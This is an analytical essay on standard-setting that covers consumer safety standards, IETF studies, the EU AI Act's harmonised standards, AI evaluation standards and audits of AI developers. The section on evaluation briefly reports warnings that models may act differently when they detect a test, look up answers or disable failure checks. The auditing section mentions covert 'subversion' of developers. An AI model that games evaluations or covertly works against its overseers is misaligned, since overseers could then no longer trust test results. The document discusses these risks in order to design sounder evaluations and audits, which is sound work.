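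The number of products that standards cover also matters. By Cheit's count, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) had adopted about a dozen safety standards since 1973, and courts had struck down several of them. UL had more than 500 in force. Even if the government's standards were stricter, a household might have got more protection from the private ones, because most of its appliances had no government standard.

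Cheit's comparison is more relevant to quality than the IETF studies are, because it concerns how much the standards demand. Its four pairs of cases show that private standards are not always more lenient than public ones, but they cannot show how often private standards are at least as strict. The evidence is also more than 35 years old.

### Injuries as a test of adequacy

Government agencies have to decide when a voluntary standard is good enough to rely on. In the 1980s, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) proposed to formally recognise selected private standards, but Cheit reports that it backed away when it met intense opposition. Injury figures seem the obvious way to settle such a dispute, because safety standards are meant to prevent injuries.

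*Assessing the Human Health and Safety Impacts of Voluntary Consensus Standards* (Uy, Rosenstein and colleagues, 2022), a student project sponsored by the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), reports that standards developers have no established method for measuring how their standards affect safety. As a result, the CPSC cannot reliably determine the effect either.

The project began with 36 types of product, including smoke alarms. Most of their standards had changed significantly within about 20 years. The students wrote accounts of only four: hoverboards, cribs, hairdryers and lead in toys. They found another five interesting, including portable generators and candles, but set them aside because they lacked data or other information. They also describe how UL tried in 2021 to measure the effect of some of its own standards and found the existing data too coarse. Some reports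 covered only emergency hospital visits, for example, and injuries could fall for reasons unrelated to the standard.

A simple before-and-after comparison can greatly overstate a standard's effect. Suppose a new smoke alarm standard prevents 40% of fire deaths in homes with a compliant alarm, and 30% of homes have one after five years. If all homes started with the same risk, the standard has cut deaths by 12%. If house fires also became 15% rarer because fewer people smoke, deaths fall by 25% in total. Crediting the whole fall to the standard would make its effect look about twice as large as it was.

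Injuries can stay high because manufacturers ignore a good standard or because they follow a poor one. A working group that ANSI formed to develop a measurement method therefore distinguishes conformance from effectiveness. If manufacturers are ignoring a good standard, the government can make it mandatory, as the CPSC may do when noncompliance creates a substantial hazard. If they comply and people still get hurt, making the same standard mandatory would achieve little.

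To measure how much safety the committee gave up for consensus, the CPSC would need a good estimate of the standard's effectiveness. It would also need to know what the committee would have written if it had not needed the objectors' votes, and how many injuries that version would have prevented.

### Indirect measures of quality

Most statistical work on the quality of standards relies on indirect measures. Chiao and colleagues, for example, found that better standards tended to come from bodies friendlier to sponsors, but they had no direct measure of quality. Researchers studying IETF standards have mostly counted citations.

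In earlier drafts of the IETF study, Simcoe found that standards that took longer to write went on to receive more citations, but he found no such pattern among documents that set no standard. The model predicts this result if conflict raises the quality a draft needs to pass. But Simcoe points out that important standards may attract both more argument and more citations. Ganglmair and colleagues similarly found that published proposals with more revisions received more citations from patents, which they treat as a sign of commercial impact.

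Citations may also be a poor measure of success, let alone quality. According to McQuistin and colleagues, Huitema's study of documents from 2018 found that citation counts did not match adoption well. McQuistin and colleagues tried to predict deployment instead. They took 155 IETF documents that experts had already classified as widely deployed or not, and looked for features that distinguished the two groups.

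Documents were more likely to succeed if they replaced an earlier version of a protocol or if only the two ends of a connection had to adopt them. Those that might require changes across the whole internet did worse. Neither the number of days a document took to publish nor the number of drafts made a clear difference. A large benefit from long deliberation might have shown up here, but 155 documents are too few to rule out a modest one.

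The finding most relevant to precision is that documents with more requirement words per page, such as "must" and "should", were somewhat more likely to succeed. McQuistin and colleagues take this as a sign that clear requirements lead to robust products. The evidence is weak because the model included 48 features, of which about five would pass its lenient test of significance by chance, and this one only just passed. The count also includes "may" and "optional", so a committee that settled every dispute by allowing both solutions would score well even if products built to its standard could not work together.

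Deployment is a measure of acceptability, which committees might increase by accepting lower quality. A vague standard that every firm already meets, for example, could have high deployment figures.

Studies since 2020 have produced better data on delay, participation and deployment, but hardly any direct measurements of what the texts require or how consistently people interpret them. Researchers are still discussing what to measure. *Analysing Internet Standards Data* (Castro, Yanagida and McQuistin, July 2026) proposed a classification of possible measurements, with cautions about how to interpret them.

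The IETF's public archive would allow a fairly simple test of whether compromise makes standards vaguer. A researcher could collect clauses that working groups rewrote after objections, show each engineer either the old or the new wording, and ask whether a given product complies. If 90% of engineers would pass the product under the old wording and 80% under the new, two engineers picked at random would agree 82% of the time on the old wording and 68% on the new. About 150 independent pairs of verdicts on each version would usually be enough to detect a difference of that size.

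## The European standards for the AI Act

Outsiders could not run that test on the European standards for artificial intelligence (AI) because CEN and CENELEC keep their working drafts confidential. But the dates, the legal texts and one enquiry draft are public, and they show what happened when a committee had a legal deadline and the fallback changed during its work.

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. It leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards. In May 2023, before the Act was final, the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, cybersecurity and quality management. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the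 Commission had not yet requested standards for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots.

### Why the stakes were high

Once the Commission cites a harmonised standard in the Official Journal, firms that follow it are presumed to comply with the law (the "presumption of conformity"), and the authorities must prove otherwise. A lax clause can therefore weaken enforcement, which gives firms and public-interest groups more reason to fight over the standard.

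Without a standard, providers must still obey the Act, but they have to find their own way to demonstrate compliance, which Smith describes as more complex and costly. Firms therefore had good reason to accept a fairly strict draft, provided that the law applied on time.

The Commission also reviews each standard before citing it. Its checklist requires reproducible tests and clear wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of detail, structure, scope, and how they fitted together. A vague compromise could therefore satisfy the committee but fail to get the legal status that firms wanted.

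### Who writes the standards

CEN and CENELEC set up Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) in June 2021. About 200 people from 22 European countries registered for its November 2025 plenary, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps produce. In *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, Smith counts hundreds of experts from 35 countries and calls the committee the largest and most inclusive anyone in the field has seen.

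Groups whose members each have little at stake tend to be missing from such committees, but the EU pays four organisations to represent small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment. Their grants total about €4.2 million a year for all their standards work, not just AI. The small-business organisation leads the working group on risk and quality management, and the consumer organisation has experts in every working group. The environmental organisation seems mainly to monitor the work.

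Corporate Europe Observatory, a civil society organisation, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated AI standard-setting. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the consultants' clients, and the committee's minutes and working documents.

In its reply, the European Commission cited a committee survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. But an independent expert may be a consultant with clients in the industry, and the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. A headcount also does not measure who does the drafting.

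The Commission argued that drafts and minutes are not part of EU law, so a court ruling that gives the public access to cited standards does not cover them. It also argued that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. It refused to extend the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups to the committee, saying they would exclude AI providers whose expertise the committee needs. The need for expertise is a good reason to let people with an interest take part, but a weaker reason to keep their interests secret. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced a request for more openness.

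### The missed deadlines and the October 2025 measures

The Commission's first deadline for the standards was April 2025. Kroet's *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act* reports that CEN-CENELEC said that month the work would continue into 2026. The Commission issued an amended request in June 2025. *Standards in support of AI Act* (Council of the European Union, 2025), a set of slides from the committee's secretariat, gives the new deadline as August 2026, when the high-risk rules were due to take effect, but the European Parliament briefing gives August 2025. The full set was not ready by either date.

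In mid-October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC asked JTC 21 to form a small group of already-active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. The working groups would then see each draft for information and final comments before the public enquiry. If a draft passed the enquiry, CEN and CENELEC would skip the formal vote and deal with any comments in the next edition. CEN and CENELEC aimed to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

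Normally, a country can send comments during the enquiry and see how the committee has responded before it votes again. Under the October measures, comments on a draft that passes cannot change the edition that firms will use. A country that wants a clause changed has to vote against the whole draft, which risks further delay. This gives the small group much of the power of a drafter making a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Whether that weakens a standard depends on what the group wants, and the announcement did not name its members.

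Smith reports heated debates among the experts about working methods, participation rules and governance, and sees a tension between meeting the August 2026 deadline and producing sound standards with broad support. Smith does not say who objected or which clauses were in dispute, so it is hard to tell whether the objectors feared weaker standards or mainly resented losing control of the text.

CEN and CENELEC answered that the measures were exceptional and temporary, that the working groups would still see every draft, and that the enquiry would remain open to all stakeholders. This is a reasonable argument that stakeholders kept their access, but a weaker one that they kept their influence, because people could comment but could not change the first edition, although countries kept their votes.

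### What happened to the quality management standard

The first requested standard to reach public enquiry was the draft prEN 18286. It covers the quality management system, meaning the procedures a provider uses to ensure its AI systems comply with the Act. According to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, national bodies could vote and comment on it from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026, and 17 partner and liaison organisations could also comment.

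The committee then revised the draft and put it to a formal vote, so the October shortcut did not apply to this standard. The vote ran from 14 May to 11 June 2026, according to ISS, Serbia's standards body. CEN and CENELEC published the standard that summer as EN 18286:2026. The Commission's decision to cite it took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

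| Stage | Duration |
|---|---|
| Commission's request to start of enquiry | 29 months |
| Public enquiry | 12 weeks |
| Revision | 16 weeks |
| Formal vote | 4 weeks |
| End of vote to citation | 18 weeks |

Skipping the revision and the formal vote would have saved at most 20 weeks out of almost 41 months. Most of the time passed before the enquiry, so faster drafting could have saved much more than a shorter voting procedure.

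The committee could also have finished sooner by adopting ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for managing AI. The Commission ruled that out because the standard's aim and concept of risk differed from the Act's. A provider could have met the international standard without doing what the Act requires, so part of the delay came from developing a more valid standard.

### Draft and final wording

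Part of the enquiry draft is public in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), but readers have to buy the final standard. Catalogues such as the one from Estonia's standards body, EVS (2026), give the final standard's scope for free, so outsiders can at least compare the scope clause in the two versions.

The draft's scope covers defining, implementing, maintaining and improving a quality management system for organisations that provide AI systems. The final version drops "improvement" and adds that the standard is primarily for organisations that put high-risk systems on the market or into service, and is not specific to any sector.

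The final scope is slightly clearer about who the standard is for. Its coverage is probably about the same, since the word "primarily" does not exclude anyone. Dropping "improvement" could weaken the standard if the committee also deleted the draft's requirement that providers "continually improve" their system. But it could just be tidying, since a scope clause sets no requirements. The comparison shows that the standard arrived late, but it offers no good evidence that the standard became weaker.

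The draft is more precise about procedures than about results. It requires a provider to identify the legal requirements, choose a strategy for meeting them and document it, and an assessor can check each of these steps. To show that a system is accurate or robust enough, the provider may use other harmonised standards, common specifications, or a technical solution of its own. Two assessors could therefore disagree about whether a system is good enough even when they agree that its paperwork is complete.

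The Act itself could explain the wording, because it calls for a quality management system and lets providers choose how to comply. A divided committee might well have written the same text, since requiring a process avoids an argument about results. Earlier working drafts might show whether the committee removed anything stricter, but they are not public.

By 21 October 2026, EN 18286 was the only requested standard that had been published and cited, and the rest were still in development. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), from early December, still describes it as the first. EN 18286 gives a presumption of conformity only with Article 17 of the Act, which covers quality management, and not with the requirements for accuracy, data or human oversight. The risk management group planned to finish its draft by mid-December 2025, but the Slovenian edition, SIST's *AI Risk Management* (2026),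 is dated July 2026.

### How the delay changed the law

On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws that would have made the start of the high-risk rules depend on whether support tools, including harmonised standards, were available. This would have changed the fallback, because late standards would have meant late obligations, at least until any final date in the law. Firms that disliked the rules could therefore have gained from a slow committee.

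Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), signed on 8 July, postpones the rules as follows:

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and law enforcement | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that other EU safety laws cover | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

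The new regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the original dates. Its recitals, which give the reasons for it, mention the delayed standards twice. They also mention delays in setting up national authorities and assessment systems, so the delayed standards were only part of the reason for the regulation.

With fixed dates, delaying a standard no longer postpones the law. As the dates approach, firms again risk having to comply without a standard, which should make them more willing to agree on one. The extra 16 months may still let some systems that would have had to comply under the original dates avoid the rules for years. A high-risk system that is lawfully on the market before the rules apply can generally stay on sale without meeting them, as long as its design does not change significantly.

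### The Commission's power to write its own specifications

If the requested standards are late or inadequate, Article 41 of the Act allows the Commission to set its own technical requirements, called common specifications, which can also give a presumption of conformity. The Commission could therefore act as the tie-breaker in Farrell and Simcoe's model.

Such a threat works only if the committee believes it. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it was concerned about the delay but was not planning common specifications at that stage. It said it might issue guidance to fill the gap, and would reconsider common specifications if the finished standards were inadequate. JTC 21 therefore had more reason to get the text right than to hurry, since a poor standard risked its control of the subject and a late one mainly risked some guidance.

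The recitals of the Omnibus regulation put more pressure on the Commission by calling for measures that support compliance to be ready in time. But writing common specifications would be a much larger job than reviewing drafts. The Commission could settle a dispute between two workable test methods, but where no good method exists, it would have as much trouble as JTC 21.

### Conflict, novelty and workload

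The parties explain the delay differently. In the September 2025 slides, the secretariat said that the standards were complex and the first of their kind, that consensus takes time, and that many experts were new to drafting standards. The Commission told the November plenary that the main cause was a shortage of technical expertise. Smith adds that the Commission asked for standards in areas with no established state of the art. The secretariat and the Commission needed the cooperation of the committee's members and had little reason to blame them, so both may have understated the conflict.

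The state of the individual drafts in December 2025, as ETUC describes it, suggests that the causes varied:

- The group working on datasets had no working draft ready and was asking for more contributions, which points to a lack of people or knowledge.
- The cybersecurity group was rewriting its draft because the Commission had found that it did not yet meet the conditions for a harmonised standard. That kind of delay comes from a demanding reviewer.
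- The risk management group was working through more than 400 requests for reconsideration. This is the clearest sign of conflict, though the requests are confidential and some may have been about drafting errors.

The quality management standard came first. This fits the novelty explanation, since the committee could draw on established quality management standards from other fields. It also fits the conflict explanation, because a committee writing a standard about procedures can leave the hardest arguments about results to other documents.

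Standards can take a long time even when their subject is not new. Smith notes that the revision of a European cement standard has taken more than a decade. The Omnibus proposal cannot explain why the committee missed its first deadline, because the Commission published the proposal seven months after that deadline. Firms may have hoped for a postponement before then, but they could not count on one.

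The delay before the first drafts reached enquiry was probably due mostly to novelty and workload, and partly to conflict, especially in risk management. A stronger test would follow Simcoe's IETF study and compare how long JTC 21 takes to produce requested standards with how long it takes to produce its other documents, which give firms no legal protection.

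## Standards for evaluating advanced AI systems

JTC 21 had few established test methods to draw on, and committees elsewhere have the same problem. An evaluation standard sets out how to test an AI system and report the results. For large language models, the test is often a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks that a computer marks. The main difficulty is specifying the test precisely enough, because small choices by the tester can reverse the result.

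### What two testers have to agree on

Suppose a standard tells testers to find out whether a model can break into a computer network. Two competent testers could reach different verdicts because they differed on any of these points:

- The system version. Companies that host the same model may compress it or limit how much text it can handle, which can change its abilities.
- Tools and safeguards. One tester may give the model web access, or switch off the filters that make it refuse dangerous requests.
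- Elicitation, the effort spent drawing out the model's abilities. One tester may use a simple prompt, while another spends a week improving it.
- The number of attempts at each task.
- Test secrecy. A model that saw the questions in training will score too high.
- Scoring. Another AI model often grades the answers, and two graders can disagree.
- Uncertainty. One tester may take a score at face value, while another allows for luck.
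- The pass mark.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) covers most of these points. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU, wrote it as guidance for outside evaluators.

Even if 90% of testers make the usual choice on each of the eight points, and the choices are independent, two testers will match on all eight only 20% of the time. Many mismatches would not affect the verdict, but a difference in the number of attempts easily could.

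### One attempt or ten

Suppose a standard classifies a model as dangerous if it can complete a certain hacking task, but does not specify the number of attempts. A model that succeeds on 20% of independent attempts has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

A tester who makes one attempt will probably report that the model cannot do the task, and a tester who makes ten will probably report that it can. Both have followed the standard, but they reach opposite verdicts 74% of the time. Requiring ten attempts would reduce the rate of disagreement between two testers to 19%, and requiring 30 would reduce it to less than 1%.

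The standard must also specify how to combine ten results into one verdict. Testers have an 89% chance of classing this model as able to do the task if they require only one success, but a 0.6% chance if they require at least six.

How many attempts a test should allow, and how many must succeed, depends on the purpose of the test. A criminal misusing a model needs only one success if he can keep trying and can tell when an attempt has worked. A bank that lets a model make payments needs it to work every time, and a model that succeeds on 90% of attempts will get through ten in a row only about 35% of the time, if the attempts are independent. Testing with a single attempt makes the model look safer than it is in the first case and more reliable than it is in the second.

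The 89% figure also holds only if the attempts are independent. Suppose a model scores 20% on a benchmark of 100 tasks. If it has a 20% chance on each task, it will solve about 89 of them at least once in ten attempts, but if it always solves the same 20 tasks, it will still solve only those 20. Testers therefore need to report results for each task as well as the average.

Princeton researchers make a similar point in their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). They tested 14 models as agents, which carry out tasks through a series of actions, and ran each task five times. The same agent often got different results on the same task. Between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily but reliability improved only slightly. Testers would have to repeat tasks to find out whether newer models are more consistent.

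### How certain a score is

Suppose the pass mark is 80% and a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. One tester passes it, but another calculates a 95% confidence interval of about 76% to 90% and refuses to pass it, because the model might score below 80% on similar questions. To satisfy the second tester, the model would need to answer 87 of 100 questions correctly, or about 824 of 1,000.

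NIST's AI 800-3 (February 2026) distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider range of questions they represent. If a model gives the same 83 correct answers every time, the first figure has no uncertainty, but the second still has a margin of about seven points either way. A standard that requires "accuracy with a confidence interval" would need to specify which accuracy.

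Elicitation can add to the uncertainty, because if testers keep adjusting the prompt until the score goes up, part of the gain may be luck. The International Network therefore advises them to use separate questions for the final score, and suggests using 70–80% of the questions for tuning and the rest for scoring. With a 100-question benchmark, that leaves about 25 for scoring, and the margin of error on a score near 80% grows to about 16 points. The Network notes that a very large benchmark could use a smaller share for tuning.

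### ISO and NIST

SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI, is writing the 42119 series of documents on AI testing. Part 2, which ISO (2025) published in November 2025, applies existing software testing standards to AI. ISO (2025) records that Part 3, on verification and validation, went back to the committee in October 2025. A second draft reached the approval stage in February 2026. ISO's catalogue lists Part 3 as "under publication", dated October 2025, so the entry may be out of date.

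Parts 7 and 8 are more relevant to advanced models, but both are at an early stage. Part 7 covers red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. ISO (2025) registered the project in April 2025 and describes the planned content as "technology-agnostic guidance". Part 8, which Singapore proposed, covers generative AI systems that respond to text with text. More than 35 national bodies attended the April 2026 meeting that considered it, according to IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026). A working group has prepared a draft, but ISO still lists part 8 as a new project.

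SC 42 registered parts 7 and 8 as Technical Specifications from the start, so their lower status does not reflect a failed vote. That status makes them easier to approve, because blocking one takes 11 of 30 participating countries instead of eight. AI developers have no vote, but they can supply experts and lobby national bodies.

NIST's "zero drafts" are meant to speed up this process. NIST writes a complete text with public input and submits it to the American committee that deals with SC 42. After that, NIST has no special vote or veto. One of the two drafts covers testing, but at the end of July 2026 NIST had only an outline of it.

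That outline, NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), covers definitions and how to choose an evaluation approach. It leaves specific methods to the tester because NIST thinks they are changing too fast to standardise. No committee has voted on the outline, so bargaining between members cannot explain its lack of detail. NIST may have avoided subjects that would attract objections later, but the newness of the methods is enough to explain the omission.

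The other zero draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), is a template for describing AI models and datasets to the public. Only one of its eight main fields for models is compulsory, the one that identifies the model, so a developer could comply without reporting any test results. A more detailed default profile recommends reporting evaluations but does not require it. NIST took comments on this draft until 16 September 2026.

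NIST also writes guidance outside the consensus process. Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces AI 800-2, a voluntary guide released as a draft in January 2026. Anyone could comment until the end of March, but NIST decides what to change and does not plan to publish the comments. The International Network's July 2026 guidance builds on the draft and still cites the January version. The Princeton researchers want repeated runs to be a basic requirement, and they object that the draft treats the number of attempts mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty.

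In August 2026, NIST released another draft, AI 200-2, to help organisations build their own evaluations instead of using "one-size-fits-all tests" (ANSI, *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework*, 2026). A hospital's own test may be more valid for its patients than a general benchmark, but other hospitals would struggle to compare their results with that hospital's.

The table compares the International Network's guidance with the default profile in NIST's documentation draft.

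| Point | International Network | NIST documentation profile |
|---|---|---|
| Version | record the version and who hosts it | must identify the model |
| Tools and safeguards | record whether safeguards are on, and why | no separate field |
| Elicitation | use separate questions for tuning and scoring | no separate field |
| Attempts | make several; evaluator chooses how many | no separate field |
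| Secrecy | private questions reduce the risk of leaks | should describe test data that it cannot disclose |
| Scoring | check AI graders against human judgements | should say which methods are automated |
| Uncertainty | report it, for example as a confidence interval | optional |
| Pass mark | outside the scope | no separate field |

The Network mostly asks evaluators to explain their choices. Two evaluators who follow its guidance can still reach opposite verdicts, but readers can see why. A reader can calculate the 89% figure for ten independent attempts from a reported 20% success rate per attempt, but not from a report that says only that the model failed. Good reporting can make up for some of the imprecision in a test. Guidance on reporting is probably also easier to agree on, because firms do not have to accept a particular pass mark.

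### The EU code, consortia and STREAM

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has more legal weight. Independent experts wrote it for the European Commission and finished it in July 2025. Developers could comment on the drafts but had no vote, and signing is voluntary. Signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act until there is a harmonised standard.

According to the International Network, the code requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity (the test is sound), external validity (its results apply to real use) and reproducibility (others can repeat it). These goals are demanding, but they do not determine how many attempts a tester should make or what score is good enough.

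MLCommons, a consortium of technology companies and academics, avoids many of these disagreements by running a test itself. Its AILuminate benchmark, which reached version 1.0 in December 2024, measures how often chatbots respond unsafely to prompts about 12 kinds of hazard. MLCommons keeps the official test prompts secret, scores the responses with its own automated graders and gives each chatbot one of five grades. The grades are close to a pass mark, but most of them depend on a comparison with reference models, so a good grade does not mean that a chatbot is safe enough for a particular use.

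The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, publishes advisory reports on evaluation practices. Outsiders have no vote on them. STREAM, a proposal that researchers published in 2025, sets out what developers should report about tests for chemical and biological risks, such as the model version, the elicitation methods and the uncertainty of the results. It did not need a committee's approval, but developers are free to ignore it. Like the Network's guidance, it is mainly a way to make different tests easier to interpret.

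### Why evaluation differs from compatibility

An AI developer gains much less from using the same test as its rivals than a browser maker gains from supporting the same video codec as other browsers. Shared tests help buyers compare models, and Amironesei and Dunietz report that companies expect standard documentation to save time and effort. But a developer whose model would do badly in the comparison may prefer its own test.

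Developers who help write a test may also face costs that depend on its results. Suppose a firm must spend €10 million on safeguards if testers find that its model can complete the hacking task. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success, the firm's expected cost is €2 million when testers make one attempt and €8.9 million when they make ten. The firm can oppose specifying a number of attempts in the standard, then choose a tester who makes only one, without having to argue for a single attempt.

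Keeping developers off the committee would remove this conflict of interest, but also much of the expertise. Developers know which prompts work well and may know whether the test questions were in the training data. Governments have built up some expertise of their own. In the United States, a NIST centre evaluates models and makes voluntary agreements with their developers, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Because the agreements are voluntary, the centre still depends on the developers' cooperation.

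Unlike a smoke alarm, a model can also react to being tested. The International Network warns that models may behave differently when they detect signs of an evaluation. They may also look up the answers online, or disable the checks that would show they had failed. A tester who follows the standard exactly can therefore get a precise but wrong measure of how the model behaves in use.

Tests for advanced AI systems become obsolete much faster than tests for most physical products. Suppose the best model scores 60% on a new benchmark and the error rate halves every six months. The best score will be 90% after a year and more than 99% after three years, the time an ISO project has to reach the approval stage. By then, the benchmark could no longer distinguish between the best models.

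Consensus procedures also make it hard to keep a test secret. National bodies circulate drafts for comment, and anyone can buy the published standard. A developer could then train a model on the test questions, deliberately or by accident. Printing the questions in the standard would therefore be unwise, even if the committee had agreed immediately on an excellent set.

### Separating the rules from the tests

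The committee could agree on rules that should last, while a smaller group updates the tests. The rules could require testers to record every attempt, keep the questions used for tuning separate from those used for scoring, and report uncertainty. The smaller group would write new questions, keep them secret, and retire them once models could reliably answer them.

NIST's documentation draft has a similar structure. The base template is meant to suit all uses, and anyone can write a profile that adapts it to a particular sector or level of risk. A profile can make an optional field compulsory but cannot contradict the template. For the tests themselves, a standard could rely on an outside programme such as the one NIST launched in July 2026, which keeps its test data hidden from models before testing, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

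The main advantage of separating an evaluation's rules from its questions is that each can change at its own speed. If the rules last five years and a set of questions lasts nine months, a committee that needs three years for each edition can keep the rules current but not the questions. The separation also lets the committee debate the rules in public without revealing the questions.

The test questions largely determine how strict the standard is, since a requirement to score 80% demands little if the questions are easy. Firms would therefore have good reason to seek influence over the smaller group that sets the questions, where the usual rules on balance, comments and appeals might not apply. Outsiders could not check the questions while they were in use. The standards body could limit developers' seats on the group and publish each set of questions after retiring it, but by then models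 might already have passed a test that was too easy.

Profiles create a similar problem. If anyone can write one, developers can choose the most lenient. NIST's draft also lets them claim conformity with the base template alone. Buyers or regulators would have to specify which profile they wanted.

Frequent updates also make results harder to compare over time. If one model scores 82% on the spring questions and its successor scores 78% in the autumn, the new model may be worse or the questions may be harder. The group could find out by giving both sets of questions to the same models, but this would take more testing. The International Network recommends version numbers that distinguish major redesigns from small corrections. Readers could then at least tell which version of the test a model had passed.

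It is also hard to know which rules will last. A requirement for ten attempts becomes less adequate as models become cheaper to run, because attackers can afford more attempts. A model that succeeds on 1% of attempts has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, but about a 63% chance in 100. The committee could instead require testers to allow as many attempts as a realistic attacker could afford, and have the smaller group publish that number each year.

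There is less reason to delegate the pass mark. It depends partly on how much risk people should accept, and being good at writing tests does not qualify someone to decide that. The committee could set the acceptable level of risk and let the smaller group work out which score corresponds to it on each new set of questions.

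## Standards for auditing AI developers

A test shows how one model behaved under certain conditions. Governments, customers and insurers may also want to know whether its developer ran the right tests, reported them honestly and acted on the results. Most of the evidence is inside the company, so they need an independent auditor to examine it. An audit standard specifies what the auditor must check and who is fit to do it.

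Auditors can examine a developer's management system, a particular claim about a model, or the developer's compliance with its own safety framework, a document that describes how it handles severe risks. Suppose a developer says its new model can't help a beginner break into a bank's network. A management system audit checks whether the developer has a proper procedure for testing models and follows it. A claim audit checks whether the evidence shows that the model can't give this help. A framework audit checks whether the developer ran the tests it had promised. A developer can follow its procedure, run every promised test and still be wrong about the model, because the tests were too weak to reveal what it can do.

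### What an ISO certificate shows

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, the main international standard for AI management systems, in December 2023. An organisation that wants to comply must adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, audit itself, and correct what goes wrong. An annex lists 38 controls, such as keeping event logs. The organisation decides which ones it needs and must justify leaving any out.

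ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, applies to the companies that issue the certificates. It adds to ISO's general rules for these companies, which forbid them to sell advice on management systems. The additions cover what auditors must know about AI and how to calculate the length of an audit. Certificates normally last three years, with a shorter audit each year.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that an outside auditor found a working management system in the part of the organisation it covers. It doesn't show that any model passed a test, because the standard sets no pass marks for models. The developer may also release several new models before the certificate expires.

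Auditors check only a sample of the records. If staff ignored the testing procedure in 5% of projects and the auditor picks 20 projects at random, the auditor has a 36% chance of finding no violations. With 60 projects, that chance falls below 5%, but the audit takes about three times as long.

### Why procedures are easier to agree on

Suppose five developers on a committee consider two requirements. Recording every safety test would cost each of them €200,000. Passing a demanding hacking test would cost four of them nothing, but the fifth would have to spend €10 million on safeguards. The fifth developer would oppose the test and probably accept the record-keeping. Even if nobody knew whose model would fail, each developer would face an expected cost of €2 million from the test, ten times the cost of keeping records.

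Process requirements are most useful when other audits depend on them. An auditor can't check a claim about a model if the developer kept no record of failed tests. Procedures also stay relevant longer than benchmarks.

Some evidence suggests that management standards can change results. Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Covenants with Weak Swords*, found that American facilities certified to ISO 14001, an environmental management standard, reduced their pollution more than uncertified facilities. But a factory can check whether its procedures work by measuring its emissions, whereas an AI developer with no reliable measure of dangerous behaviour could follow its procedures faithfully without making its models safer.

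### Auditing a claim

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, audited the claims in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report about the danger of catastrophe from models that automate research. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR assessed, among other things, whether the report gave enough evidence for each major claim. The report relied heavily on non-public evidence, including an internal survey of how staff used the model. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work with Anthropic, but did not review whether the company was right to leave it out. Readers therefore got an informed second opinion but could not fully check it.

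Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organising audits around claims that the evaluator tries to verify or disprove. Apollo is now doing this at OpenAI. One claim, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is that models have not attempted "subversion" during internal use, meaning they have not covertly worked against their developer.

A claim that something never happened is hard to audit. If an evaluator reads 3,000 randomly chosen records and finds no instance of it, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000 (at 95% confidence), or about 10,000 instances in ten million records. This calculation assumes that the evaluator would recognise every instance. An audit standard would have to specify how large a search is needed to support such a claim, or two auditors could reach opposite opinions from the same records.

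### The Illinois audit requirement

Illinois's SB 315 is the first US state law to require outside audits of AI developers. From 2028, developers that train the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe each deviation and recommend improvements (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the report. The penalty for a first violation, such as failing to get an audit, is up to $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of a covered developer's annual revenue.

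Lawyers describe the scope of the audit differently. Levi and colleagues say it covers the developer's obligations under the act. DLA Piper (2026), quoting the statute, says it covers only compliance with the section on safety frameworks, and the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor says the same. The narrower scope is more likely to be right because it follows the statute's wording. If so, a developer that reported a safety incident late might still get a clean audit.

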